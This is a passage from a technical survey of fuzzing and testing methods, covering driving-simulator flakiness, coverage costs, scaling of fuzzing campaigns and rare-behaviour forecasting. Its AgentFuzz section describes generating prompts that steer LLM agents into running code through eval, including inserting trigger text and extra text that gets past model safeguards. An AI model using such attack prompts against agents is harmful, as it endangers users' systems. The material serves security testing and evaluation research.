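Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random settings of their simulators where they could, but other vehicles in CARLA turn in random directions at intersections, and they found no way to control this. Results can vary even in a simulator without such random choices. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), an identical simulation gave varying results over 30 repeats even without simulated sensor noise, partly because the driving software's motion controller used a non-deterministic solver. Removing the sensor noise cut the spread between runs by a factor of 2.8 and barely changed the average.

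The system under test can also be random by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a policy that samples its actions, so the same instruction in the same surroundings can produce different movements. Such a policy breaks MDPFuzz's assumption that actions are repeatable, even if the simulator is deterministic.

In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, meaning they sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Even a low rate is a problem for a fuzzer, because it searches for rare events. If it runs 1,000 harmless scenarios and each has a 1% chance of failing through a simulator glitch, it will record about ten false failures.

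That study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a dataset but risky when looking for faults, because a car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten is still dangerous. Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, described critical failures that occur only occasionally. Testing teams, system owners and suppliers often had to coordinate to reproduce them.

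### From one simulator to another

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian warning system called PeVi in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In their simple test scene, a car drives along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses from the right. A genetic search varied the speeds, the pedestrian's starting point and the direction of walking. They ran the search 40 times in each simulator, which gave 400 dangerous scenarios for each. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had failed to detect the danger.

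The search found similar numbers of violations in the two simulators, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then replayed each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Found in | Replayed in | Violations that recurred | Other scenarios that became violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34.1%) | 38 of 171 (22.2%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (89.8%) | 0 of 164 (0.0%) |

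The last column gives a baseline for the replay. In Pro-SiVIC, scenarios that had produced violations in PreScan were only about 1.5 times as likely to produce a violation as scenarios that PeVi had handled correctly in PreScan. In the other direction, the Pro-SiVIC result predicted the PreScan result very well. A team that had measured transfer only from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan would have greatly overestimated transfer from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC.

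Most of the PreScan violations disappeared because the two simulators move cars and pedestrians differently. Of the 151 that did not recur, 106 were no longer dangerous because the car and the pedestrian stayed further apart. In the other 45, the danger remained but PeVi detected the pedestrian. In both simulators, PeVi failed in every scenario the search had found with the car travelling at 72 km/h or more. As with the trained question generators, a broad weakness carried over better than individual tests did.

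The port took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit. The search algorithm was easy to move, and most of the work went into connecting PeVi to the simulator. Pro-SiVIC sent data faster than PeVi's software could receive it, and about a fifth of the messages were lost. To compensate, Borg and colleagues ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

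Later work uses disagreements between simulators to filter out doubtful failures. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes running separate campaigns in two general-purpose simulators, then merging the results and giving priority to failures on which the simulators agree. For a lane-keeping system, the combined results predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular vehicle, better than either simulator did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) objects that each search still uses only one simulator, so it can spend time developing flaky tests that the merger then discards. The 2025 paper instead uses several simulators during the search.

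Agreement between simulators is only indirect evidence about real roads, because the simulators may share the same simplifications. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes the gap between simulation and reality from flakiness, since a simulator can give the same result every time and still be wrong about what a real car would do. Kim and colleagues did not reproduce DriveFuzz's bugs on a real vehicle, leaving that to future work, and Borg and colleagues compared only simulators. A possible intermediate step is to have a real vehicle react to virtual traffic, which tests its actual steering and brakes without endangering other road users.

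### AgentFuzz: reaching dangerous code through a prompt

One of a language-model agent's tools may pass a user's text to an operation that can damage the computer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, give an example of a document search tool. If the search text contains "source_doc:", the tool hands whatever follows to Python's eval function, which runs it as code. Their fuzzer, AgentFuzz, looks for prompts that lead an agent to such an operation:

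1. Find the dangerous operations. AgentFuzz analyses the application's source code, finds every call to a function on a prepared list, and traces the calls that lead to it.
2. Write a first prompt. A language model guesses what the tool does from the names of its classes and functions, then writes a request that should make the agent use it.
3. Run the agent and score the prompt. The score combines a rating from 0 to 10 for how well the functions that ran match the target with the inverse of the remaining distance to the dangerous call. A penalty prevents the fuzzer from choosing the same prompt too often.
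4. Change the prompt. A language model rewrites the request if the agent chose the wrong tool. If the tool's own checks blocked the text, a solver works out what they require, such as "source_doc:", and AgentFuzz inserts it.
5. Check for failure. AgentFuzz inserts a harmless command and watches whether it reaches the dangerous function.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source applications and found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of them. All 34 were exploitable, although 14 needed extra text to overcome the language model's safeguards. The vulnerabilities received 23 CVE numbers according to the abstract, though another passage in the paper gives 27. An earlier tool that only analysed the code found ten of the vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

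Without mutation, the initial prompts found 25 of the 34. When Liu and colleagues replaced these prompts with standard attack texts but kept the rest of the fuzzer, it found only 19. Knowledge of the target's code accounts for much of the success, as it does with the input generators for Java libraries.

AgentFuzz only works on applications whose source code is available, and for each one a person has to add monitoring code and specify the web address that accepts prompts. Its list of dangerous functions is written by hand, and its analysis is built for Python. Liu and colleagues chose the scoring weights using some of the same 20 applications they evaluated it on, so those applications were not strictly held out. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model may call different tools or refuse different requests.

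AgentFuzz sends one prompt at a time, so it misses attacks that need several. Liu and colleagues checked 83 calls that it had passed as safe and found one real vulnerability, in which the agent stores the harmful text and runs it only after a second message. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities among all the calls it passed, but because this estimate is based on a single case, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 50.

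AgentDoS, the fuzzer in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, uses a similar approach to write prompts that make an agent use up its computing resources. It found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents, so the approach works for another kind of vulnerability and across many applications. However, AgentDoS also has to analyse how each application manages its resources before it can write prompts. *LogicHunter* (2026) targets the frameworks developers use to build agents, where a single bug could affect many applications.

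Agents also have to be run repeatedly. In *ARIA* (2026), a language-model agent ran six tests of a car's infotainment system five times each under identical conditions, and only three gave the same verdict every time. Liu and colleagues reduced such variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, but users may run an agent with other settings.

### Before trusting a ported scenario fuzzer

Before the campaign, the tester should run one ordinary scenario about 30 times to measure how much its score varies by chance. If the variants that the fuzzer compares usually differ by less than that, it is mostly selecting lucky runs. After the campaign, the tester should rerun each failure, say ten times, and report how often it recurs. That rate should exclude the original run, since the fuzzer saved the scenario because that run failed. One replay is too few to dismiss a failure. If a scenario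 causes a crash 30% of the time, one replay misses it 70% of the time, while ten replays all miss it only about 3% of the time.

The tester should replay the failures in the second simulator, along with a sample of passed scenarios as a baseline, and if possible also replay scenarios from the second simulator in the first. When the verdicts differ, the tester can use the recorded paths to check whether the vehicles still met in the same way. If they did not, the second run was in effect a different test. The tester should still investigate a failure that appears in only one simulator, because that simulator may be the more realistic one.

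The random-search baseline should draw scenarios from the same ranges as the fuzzer and use the same validity checks and failure rules. One comparison should give both methods the same number of tests and another the same amount of time, because a fuzzer with slow feedback can do well in the first but worse than random search in the second. Another useful comparison removes each kind of feedback from the fuzzer in turn, along with the code that calculates it. In every comparison, the tester should group failures by cause before counting them.

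## Estimating the cost of larger targets and longer campaigns

The cost of a campaign is the number of tests multiplied by the cost per test. A larger target mainly makes each test more expensive, while rarer failures take more tests to find. Testers can usually measure the cost per test in an afternoon, but predicting what a longer campaign will find is much harder.

### Memory for coverage

Criteria that score each unit separately, such as neuron coverage, store a fixed amount of data per unit, so their memory grows in proportion to the number of units. NLC, which measures how strongly pairs of units in a layer vary together, needs an entry for every pair. Ren and colleagues give its memory as the sum of the squared layer widths:

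n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + …

Here nᵢ is the number of units in layer i. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 32 blocks, each with a feed-forward module that contains a layer of 11,008 units. One such layer needs 11,008² entries, or about 121 million. At four bytes per entry, one layer takes 485 MB and all 32 take 15.5 GB, which is more than the 14 GB the model's weights take in 16-bit format. The table compares four criteria on these 32 layers, also at four bytes per entry.

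| Criterion | Entries | Memory | Memory if every layer were twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 1 per unit | 1.4 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Boundary | 3 per unit | 4.2 MB | 8.5 MB |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 102 per unit | 144 MB | 287 MB |
| NLC | 1 per pair of units | 15.5 GB | 62 GB |

K-multisection coverage stores each unit's lowest and highest normal activation and a record for each of the 100 sections. Using a single bit for each section could cut the 144 MB to about 7 MB. NLC offers less room for savings. The entry for units 1 and 2 equals the entry for units 2 and 1, so storing half the table is enough, but that still takes 7.8 GB. The 15.5 GB for the full table also leaves out some units that Ren and colleagues count. Each block has three further outputs of 4,096 units, and treating each as a layer would add 6.4 GB.

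Some coverage criteria are impractical at this size. One family checks combinations of units within a layer, such as whether the tests have produced all eight on-off patterns for every group of three units. A layer of 11,008 units has about 222 billion such groups, so even at one bit per pattern, the record for one layer would take 222 GB. Another criterion, sign-sign coverage, compares every test with every other, so doubling a campaign's length quadruples the work. Ren and colleagues excluded both from their experiments.

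A tester can save memory by measuring only some of the layers. Ren and colleagues calculated causality-aware coverage on only three layers, and they recommend research into which parts of a very large model are representative. Measuring NLC on three of the wide layers would need 1.5 GB. A single layer can supply most of the score, so the score might hardly change if the tester kept the right layers. But the tester would first have to find out which layers dominate in the new model.

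### Whether feedback is worth its time

Feedback also takes time. In Ren and colleagues' classification campaigns of 10,000 texts, guidance by neuron coverage took about 97 seconds, by boundary coverage 115 seconds, and by three criteria together 265 seconds. The paper lists no time for random mutation, so these figures appear to be the time guidance added. On translation and summarisation, where the models produce longer outputs, the three criteria together took 7,702 seconds, or 0.77 seconds per text.

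With all three criteria, the guided fuzzer found 29% more adversarial texts per test than the unguided one, but each test took about 27 milliseconds longer, time that could have gone to more unguided tests. Guidance therefore finds more per hour only if an unguided test takes more than about 92 milliseconds, because only then is the extra 27 milliseconds less than 29% of the test's duration. The break-even point is about 81 milliseconds for boundary coverage alone and about one second for neuron coverage alone, which hardly increased the number of adversarial texts found per test.

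A small classifier such as BERT can process a short text on a GPU in far less than 92 milliseconds, so the unguided fuzzer would probably find adversarial texts faster on such a target. On a slow target, the same guidance could save time. This calculation assumes that random mutation would keep finding adversarial texts at the same rate. It also attributes the whole 29% gain to guidance, although some of it may come from accumulated mutations.

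### What batching gains

A GPU can process a batch of inputs in little more time than a single input. Many fuzzers for neural networks don't use this ability because they inherited a loop that mutates and runs one input at a time. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, June 2026) presents a fuzzer that uses tensor operations to carry out every step of the loop on a whole batch: selecting seeds, mutating them, running the network, updating coverage and checking for failures. Each batch contains many test problems for the same network. A problem consists of an image, a permitted range for each pixel, and the rule that the label must stay the same.

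They compared the batched method with their own one-at-a-time version on six image classifiers with 0.9 to 3.8 million parameters. The table shows results for the batched version that uses one mutation size for all pixels. A second batched version, which adapts the size to each pixel's permitted range, did slightly better.

| Images | Problems per batch | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batched | Speed-up | Increase in failing inputs |
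|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 14–15 | 79.6 | 407.3 | 5.1 times | 3.8 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100 | 15.2 | 516.4 | 34 times | 4.1 times |
| TinyImageNet | 199 | 10.9 | 395.1 | 36 times | 1.4 times |

The speed-up is convincing for small image networks, but the increase in failing inputs is harder to interpret. The batched fuzzer recorded more failures even though it spent 60 seconds on each whole batch, while the sequential one spent 60 seconds on each problem. However, the published rates suggest that the batched fuzzer counted the same easy failures many times. On the traffic signs, 407.3 inputs a second for 60 seconds on each of three networks makes about 73,300 inputs, and the fuzzer recorded 73,316 failures. Nearly every input it tried must have failed, compared with roughly 9% for the sequential fuzzer.

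Seed selection is a likely explanation. The batched fuzzer draws from a shared pool and strongly favours inputs that have already failed, so it can spend most of its time on the few images that are easiest to break. The sequential fuzzer gives every image 60 seconds. Zhang and Sui do not report how many images each fuzzer broke, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

The reported times to first failure are also doubtful. Zhang and Sui report that the sequential fuzzer took about 60.1 seconds on all three image collections, while the batched one took 1.2 seconds or less. Three such different collections are unlikely to give the same time by chance, so the sequential version probably reported its failures only at the end of each 60-second run.

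When Zhang and Sui varied the batch size on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, batches of 10 found more failures per problem than batches of 50, which found more than the largest batches. Because the time was fixed at 60 seconds, each problem in a large batch went through fewer rounds of mutation.

They leave transformers to future work. Batches have to be smaller for a language model than for a small classifier, because each text in the batch needs its own cache of intermediate results. That cache takes up the same memory as the coverage record, so a tester who chose NLC for Llama-2 would also have to use smaller batches.

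### When tests have to wait for each other

A million tests take 100 seconds at 10,000 tests a second. If each test is a two-second query to a language model and the fuzzer waits for each answer before choosing the next query, a million tests take 23 days. Running 100 queries at a time cuts this to less than six hours, but the fuzzer then has to choose 100 mutations before it sees the results of any of them.

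Speeding up the model reduces only the time spent running it. Suppose a query takes two seconds and a judge needs another second to decide whether the answer is a failure. If batching makes the model 40 times faster, a test still takes 1.05 seconds, so the campaign runs only 2.9 times faster. Testers should therefore time mutation, execution, feedback and the oracle separately before optimising any of them. The time budget should also include the time people spend confirming failures, because it grows with the number of reports.

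For a library, computing time also grows with the number of functions, because each one needs its own campaign. Qin and colleagues ran FlashFuzz for eight hours per function to look for new bugs. At that rate, the 1,813 functions with a working harness would take 14,504 hours, or about 600 days if a single process ran them one after another. The campaigns are independent, so they can run on many machines at once without becoming less effective.

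### More inputs do not guarantee more bugs

FlashFuzz runs compiled code, while TitanFuzz has a language model write whole programs. Qin and colleagues gave both tools ten minutes per function on the 643 TensorFlow functions that both support. FlashFuzz produced 59.25 million inputs, about 150 a second, and TitanFuzz produced 110,700, one every three and a half seconds. FlashFuzz produced 535 times as many inputs, but its code coverage was only marginally higher throughout the campaign.

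FlashFuzz found 25 distinct crashes, and TitanFuzz found 13, 12 of which FlashFuzz missed. FlashFuzz used about 2.4 million inputs per crash and TitanFuzz about 8,500. These ratios are rough because Qin and colleagues counted inputs on TensorFlow 2.16.1 and crashes on version 2.19.0, but the change of version can hardly explain such a large difference.

The comparison with ACETest separates input quality from input volume more clearly. On the TensorFlow functions the two tools share, FlashFuzz produced 39.0 million inputs and ACETest 38.5 million, but FlashFuzz found 21 crashes and ACETest found three, two of which FlashFuzz also found. A team that already runs FlashFuzz would therefore gain little from adding ACETest but a good deal from adding the much slower TitanFuzz. On PyTorch, however, TitanFuzz added only one crash to FlashFuzz's 17, so this advice may not hold for other libraries.

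Equal running time also did not mean equal cost, because TitanFuzz generated its programs on machines with eight GPUs each, while FlashFuzz fuzzed on machines without any. A comparison by cost would favour FlashFuzz more, but to be fair it would have to include the price of the language model that wrote FlashFuzz's harnesses.

### Why each new failure costs more than the last

Suppose each test has the same probability p of triggering a particular failure, and the tests are independent. One test misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The campaign therefore finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all the failures in the target gives the number that the campaign can expect to find:

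expected failures = [1 − (1 − p₁)^n] + [1 − (1 − p₂)^n] + …

A hypothetical target has eight failures. The most common occurs once in 10 tests, the next once in 100, and so on down to once in 100 million. After 1,000 tests, a fuzzer has almost certainly found the first two. It has a 63% chance of having found the third, 10% for the fourth and 1% for the fifth, so on average it finds about 2.74 failures.

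| Tests | Expected failures | Time at 10,000 tests a second | Time at one test every two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.74 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.74 | 0.1 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3.74 | 1 second | 5.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 4.74 | 10 seconds | 2.3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5.74 | 100 seconds | 23 days |

Each additional failure takes ten times as many tests to find as the one before. Finding the same failures sooner is much easier, because the number of tests stays the same and ten machines can run them in a tenth of the time.

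The pattern depends on how much the failures' probabilities differ. If each of the eight failures occurred once in 1,000 tests on average, 100 tests would find an average of 0.76 failures and 200 tests would find 1.45, so doubling the budget would nearly double the number found. When only one failure is left to find, the chance of finding it also grows almost in proportion to the budget until that chance is high.

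A better fuzzer raises p, the probability that a test triggers a given failure. If only 1% of inputs are valid and only valid inputs can trigger failures, a harness that makes every input valid multiplies every p by 100. In the example, this adds two failures to each row, the same as running 100 times as many tests. A team should therefore fix its harness before renting more machines.

### Evidence from nearly 300 programs

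Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found this pattern in real campaigns. They ran two popular fuzzers, libFuzzer and AFL, on three sets of programs:

- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, for six hours each and with four repeats.
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability, for six hours and with 20 repeats.
- Six open-source programs, for 96 hours each and with ten repeats, except that one of them, libxml2, ran for 90 days.

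The campaigns took more than four years of processor time. Böhme and Falk simulated different numbers of machines instead of running the campaigns on them. To simulate twice as many machines, they divided all the time stamps in their records by two. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so real campaigns would do worse.

Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of discoveries. A straight line through the OSS-Fuzz results explained more than 98% of the variation, both for coverage and for the number of campaigns that ended in a crash. The number of known vulnerabilities found in the test suite followed a similar line. For three of the six programs tested with AFL, the number of inputs AFL kept grew more slowly. For one of them, Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more than eight.

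Böhme and Falk report that 512 machines would cut the time to make the same 166 campaigns crash from almost six hours to less than a minute, but this follows directly from their method of dividing the time stamps by 512. The method does not guarantee their other finding, that the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new discoveries. For the large OSS-Fuzz set, however, that finding rests on only three doublings, from one machine to eight, because six hours of data contain just eight 45-minute periods.

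Real machines also need to share what they find. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 copies of a coverage-guided fuzzer, which covered far more code when they shared one pool of seeds than when each had its own. Without sharing, the 32 copies did not scale much better than 32 fuzzers without any feedback. The same probably applies to 100 parallel sessions with a language model, each building its own list of promising prompts.

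Longer records from OSS-Fuzz show a similar early rush of discoveries. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million sessions on 878 projects, most of which OSS-Fuzz tests in short daily sessions. The first sessions found many bugs that predated the fuzzing, and coverage kept rising in later sessions. The projects' code kept changing, so these results do not directly test the exponential cost. According to Shirai and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2021 that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzers reported. A short campaign after each change may therefore find more bugs than a long one on a single version. Retraining a model can change every weight at once, so it is worth running at least a short campaign on each new version.

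### Whether the pattern holds for AI systems

Böhme and Falk invited others to repeat their analysis with other tools and kinds of discovery. They did not report AI systems as a separate group, so their study cannot show whether fuzzing AI systems requires the same resources.

It probably does for AI libraries and compilers. These are ordinary programs, and their failures also have very uneven probabilities. For example, a single defect caused most of the crash reports on each of the three compilers that Feng and colleagues tested.

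For trained models, the return from running more tests depends on what counts as a separate failure. If one altered image in ten fools a classifier, 1,000 tests produce about 100 failing images and 10,000 produce about 1,000, so the count of failing images grows in proportion to the number of tests. But if most of these images fail for the same few reasons, the number of distinct causes found may level off early, as DriveFuzz's repeated failures from a few bugs suggest.

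A tester can check this on any target by grouping the failures from a single campaign by cause and plotting the number of causes found after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tests, with these points equally spaced on the horizontal axis. A straight line means that each new cause takes a constant multiple of the tests needed for the previous one. If the line bends upwards, additional tests find more causes than a straight line would predict. If it goes flat, a different fuzzer or new seeds will probably help more than additional time.

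Even a trend that closely fits a straight line can give a wrong forecast. When Böhme and Falk extended AFL's run on libxml2 to three months, they found two phases, each almost perfectly straight but with different slopes. A forecast from the first phase would have missed the sudden rise at the start of the second.

### What a clean campaign can show

Sooner or later a campaign stops finding failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

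(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A service that answers a million queries a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need three million tests without a failure. These would take five minutes at 10,000 tests a second, or 69 days at one test every two seconds.

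The bound also assumes that the oracle catches every failure. If it catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). The metamorphic tests on language models catch only about a quarter of wrong answers, so with a similar oracle, 3,000 tests with no detected failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%.

A tester who has already found many kinds of behaviour may want to know whether the next test is likely to show a new one. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds seen exactly once:

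chance that the next test shows something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

Suppose that in 10,000 tests of a program, 20 branches were each reached by only one test. The estimated chance that the next test reaches a new branch is 20/10,000, or one in 500.

This follows from the same probabilities as before. A kind with probability p turns up exactly once in n tests with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the first n − 1 tests miss this kind and the nth test shows it. Summing over all kinds gives the probability that the nth test shows a new kind.

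The estimate works well for branches, which are numerous, but poorly for a handful of failures. In the example with eight failures, the expected number seen exactly once after 10,000 tests is about 0.5. Most campaigns would therefore have none or one, giving an estimate of either zero or one in 10,000, while the true value is about one in 21,000. Even when the estimate is zero, four of the eight failures are probably still undiscovered.

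### Forecasting rare behaviour from a few hundred queries

Both estimates treat a test as pass or fail. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because the same query can produce different answers. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 is riskier than one it always refuses, even if a single test of each gives the same result.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, published a method in February 2025 that uses this information. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest one among far more queries than they test:

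1. Draw a few hundred queries at random from the kind expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
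5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step. The exponent would then be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. None of the 1,000 test queries came close to that probability, and sampling a single answer to each would very likely have shown no failures.

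Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and had another model write 100,000 queries per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore often accurate, but some of its forecasts are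 too far off to be useful, and there is no way to tell from a single forecast whether it is one of them.

Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. The method relies on the top ten queries in a random sample, so its forecasts can vary by chance from one sample to another.

Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular answer or keyword. Jones and colleagues chose these stand-ins because a single run of the model is enough to calculate them. Estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers per query, which would cancel the savings in computation. The single-run calculation needs the model's token probabilities, so an outside tester may not be able to use it on a closed model.

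A low maximum elicitation probability does not rule out failures either. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk separately.

### Adaptive search and different users

The bound for clean tests, the Good–Turing estimate and the forecast all assume a random sample from the inputs that matter. A fuzzer does not produce one, because it selects each input based on the results of earlier ones.

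The main problem with the 3/n bound is that the tests resemble one another. If a fuzzer makes 3,000 variants of ten photographs, the classifier may pass them all because it handles those ten photographs well, which is little evidence about how it would handle an eleventh. A fuzzer that returns to failing inputs can just as easily overestimate the failure rate. It may record failures in 20% of its tests on a model that almost never fails in ordinary use.

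The Good–Turing estimate fails because the probabilities change during the search. As a fuzzer keeps mutating familiar seeds, it triggers the same behaviours repeatedly, so few remain that it has observed only once, and the estimate falls towards zero. Then one mutation gets past a check that had blocked all the others. The fuzzer keeps that input and can now reach a whole region of new behaviour by mutating it. The estimate cannot account for this because it describes only the inputs that the fuzzer was producing before.

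A fuzzer would distort the ten highest scores used in the forecasting method. If all ten queries descended from one successful prompt, the line through their scores would describe how that prompt's variants differ rather than how risk varies among users' queries. Jones and colleagues avoid this by drawing their queries independently. They also assume attackers do not adapt, so the forecast does not cover someone who studies the model's refusals and rewrites the request.

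Even a random sample of tests is of limited use if the actual users differ from it. Suppose 3,000 tests found no failures, but 2,900 were in English and only 100 in Swahili. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for the whole set but 3% for Swahili alone. If half of the actual users write in Swahili, the tests cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 1.5%. Separate bounds for each language or topic would reveal this gap and show where another few hundred tests would help most.

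A tester who needs a failure rate should reserve part of the budget for a random sample of real or realistic inputs, chosen without the fuzzer's feedback. At two seconds a query, 3,000 such tests take 100 minutes. The tester can use the rest of the time to fuzz for failures too rare to appear in this sample. Neither part gives a failure rate for determined attackers, because they choose inputs that cause failures.

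## Testing whether a fuzzer generalises

Testing the claim that a fuzzer generalises requires a sample of targets, not just a random sample of inputs to one target. The inputs can show how often that target fails, but the claim is about targets nobody has tried yet.

### The procedure in order

1. State the claim. The claim that the fuzzer works on new targets needs a fresh campaign on each of them, the claim that its saved tests carry over needs a replay, and the claim that it still beats its rivals needs a rerun of every rival.
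2. List the targets before tuning. A team that chooses them later can drop the ones on which its fuzzer does badly. The list should cover the families, sizes and devices to which the claim applies.
3. Hold some targets out. Nobody may use them to choose a threshold, a prompt or a stopping point. If the team changes the fuzzer after seeing a result on a held-out target, that target becomes a tuning target.
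4. Give every tool the same budget, including setup and porting. Setup covers analysing source code, writing harnesses and preparing seeds, and people's hours count too. Zhang and colleagues spent about $89 on language models to run TransFuzz on PyTorch, and $42 of that paid for extracting patterns from old bug reports. A port can reuse those patterns, so the report should give one cost for the first target and another for the next.
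5. Add a random baseline with the same validity checks and the same oracle. A fuzzer can beat its rivals and still be no better than random search.
6. Repeat every campaign at least ten times and report the spread.
7. Group failures by cause before counting them.
8. Report the validity ratio and the rate of false alarms for each target. Otherwise an oracle that misfires on a new target can look like a fuzzer that does well there.

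The team should also define success before it runs anything on a held-out target, for example as finding at least 1.5 times as many distinct failures as random search. Otherwise, the team can pick whichever measure came out well.

### Reading a source-by-target table

Suppose a team tunes three fuzzers separately on each of four models, then runs every tuned version on all four. Models A1 and A2 belong to one family, and B1 and B2 belong to another. The invented numbers below are how many more distinct failures each version finds than random search with the same budget.

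| Fuzzer | Tuned on | Tested on A1 | Tested on A2 | Tested on B1 | Tested on B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | A2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | B1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | B2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | A1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | A2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | B1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | B2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | A1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
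| 3 | A2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | B1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | B2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Fuzzer 1 does well only on the diagonal, where the team tuned and tested it on the same model. Its average gain there is 3.05, the highest of the three fuzzers, but on other models it is no better than random search. It would rank first in a paper that reported only the diagonal. It could still be useful to a team that can retune it for every new model, provided the team budgets for the retuning.

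Fuzzer 2 has the lowest average gain on the models it was tuned on (the diagonal), at 2.4, but it still gains about 2.0 on other models, so it is the best choice for an unfamiliar model.

Fuzzer 3 is strong only within the family of the model it was tuned on. Its gain is about 2.5 on the other model in that family and about 1.0 on models from other families. The average over all models except the tuning model is 1.5, which is close to neither. A team that tuned on A1 and tested only on A2 would have concluded that the fuzzer generalises.

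### Targets are the sample

Running more tests on the same few targets hardly improves an estimate of how the fuzzer will do on the next one. Suppose a fuzzer's failure-finding rate varies between targets with a standard deviation b, and single tests on one target vary with a standard deviation w. With k targets and m independent tests on each, the standard error of the average rate is

√(b²/k + w²/(k × m))

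If b is 10 percentage points and w is 45, which is typical when roughly 30% of tests expose a failure, five targets with 100 tests each give a standard error of 4.9 points. Raising the number of tests to 10,000 per target lowers it only to 4.5, because the first term doesn't change. Using 20 targets with 100 tests each lowers it to 2.5, with 2,000 tests in total instead of 50,000.

The same reasoning applies when each target counts as a success or a failure. If the fuzzer succeeds on a share p of all targets, it succeeds on all n independent targets in a test with probability pⁿ. As in the bound for a clean campaign, the limit is the p that makes this probability 5%, so p = 0.05^(1/n). The table also includes two cases with one failure, which need a slightly longer calculation.

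| Successes on independent held-out targets | Success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | at least 37% |
| 5 of 5 | at least 55% |
| 4 of 5 | at least 34% |
| 14 of 14 | at least 81% |
| 13 of 14 | at least 70% |
| 29 of 29 | at least 90% |

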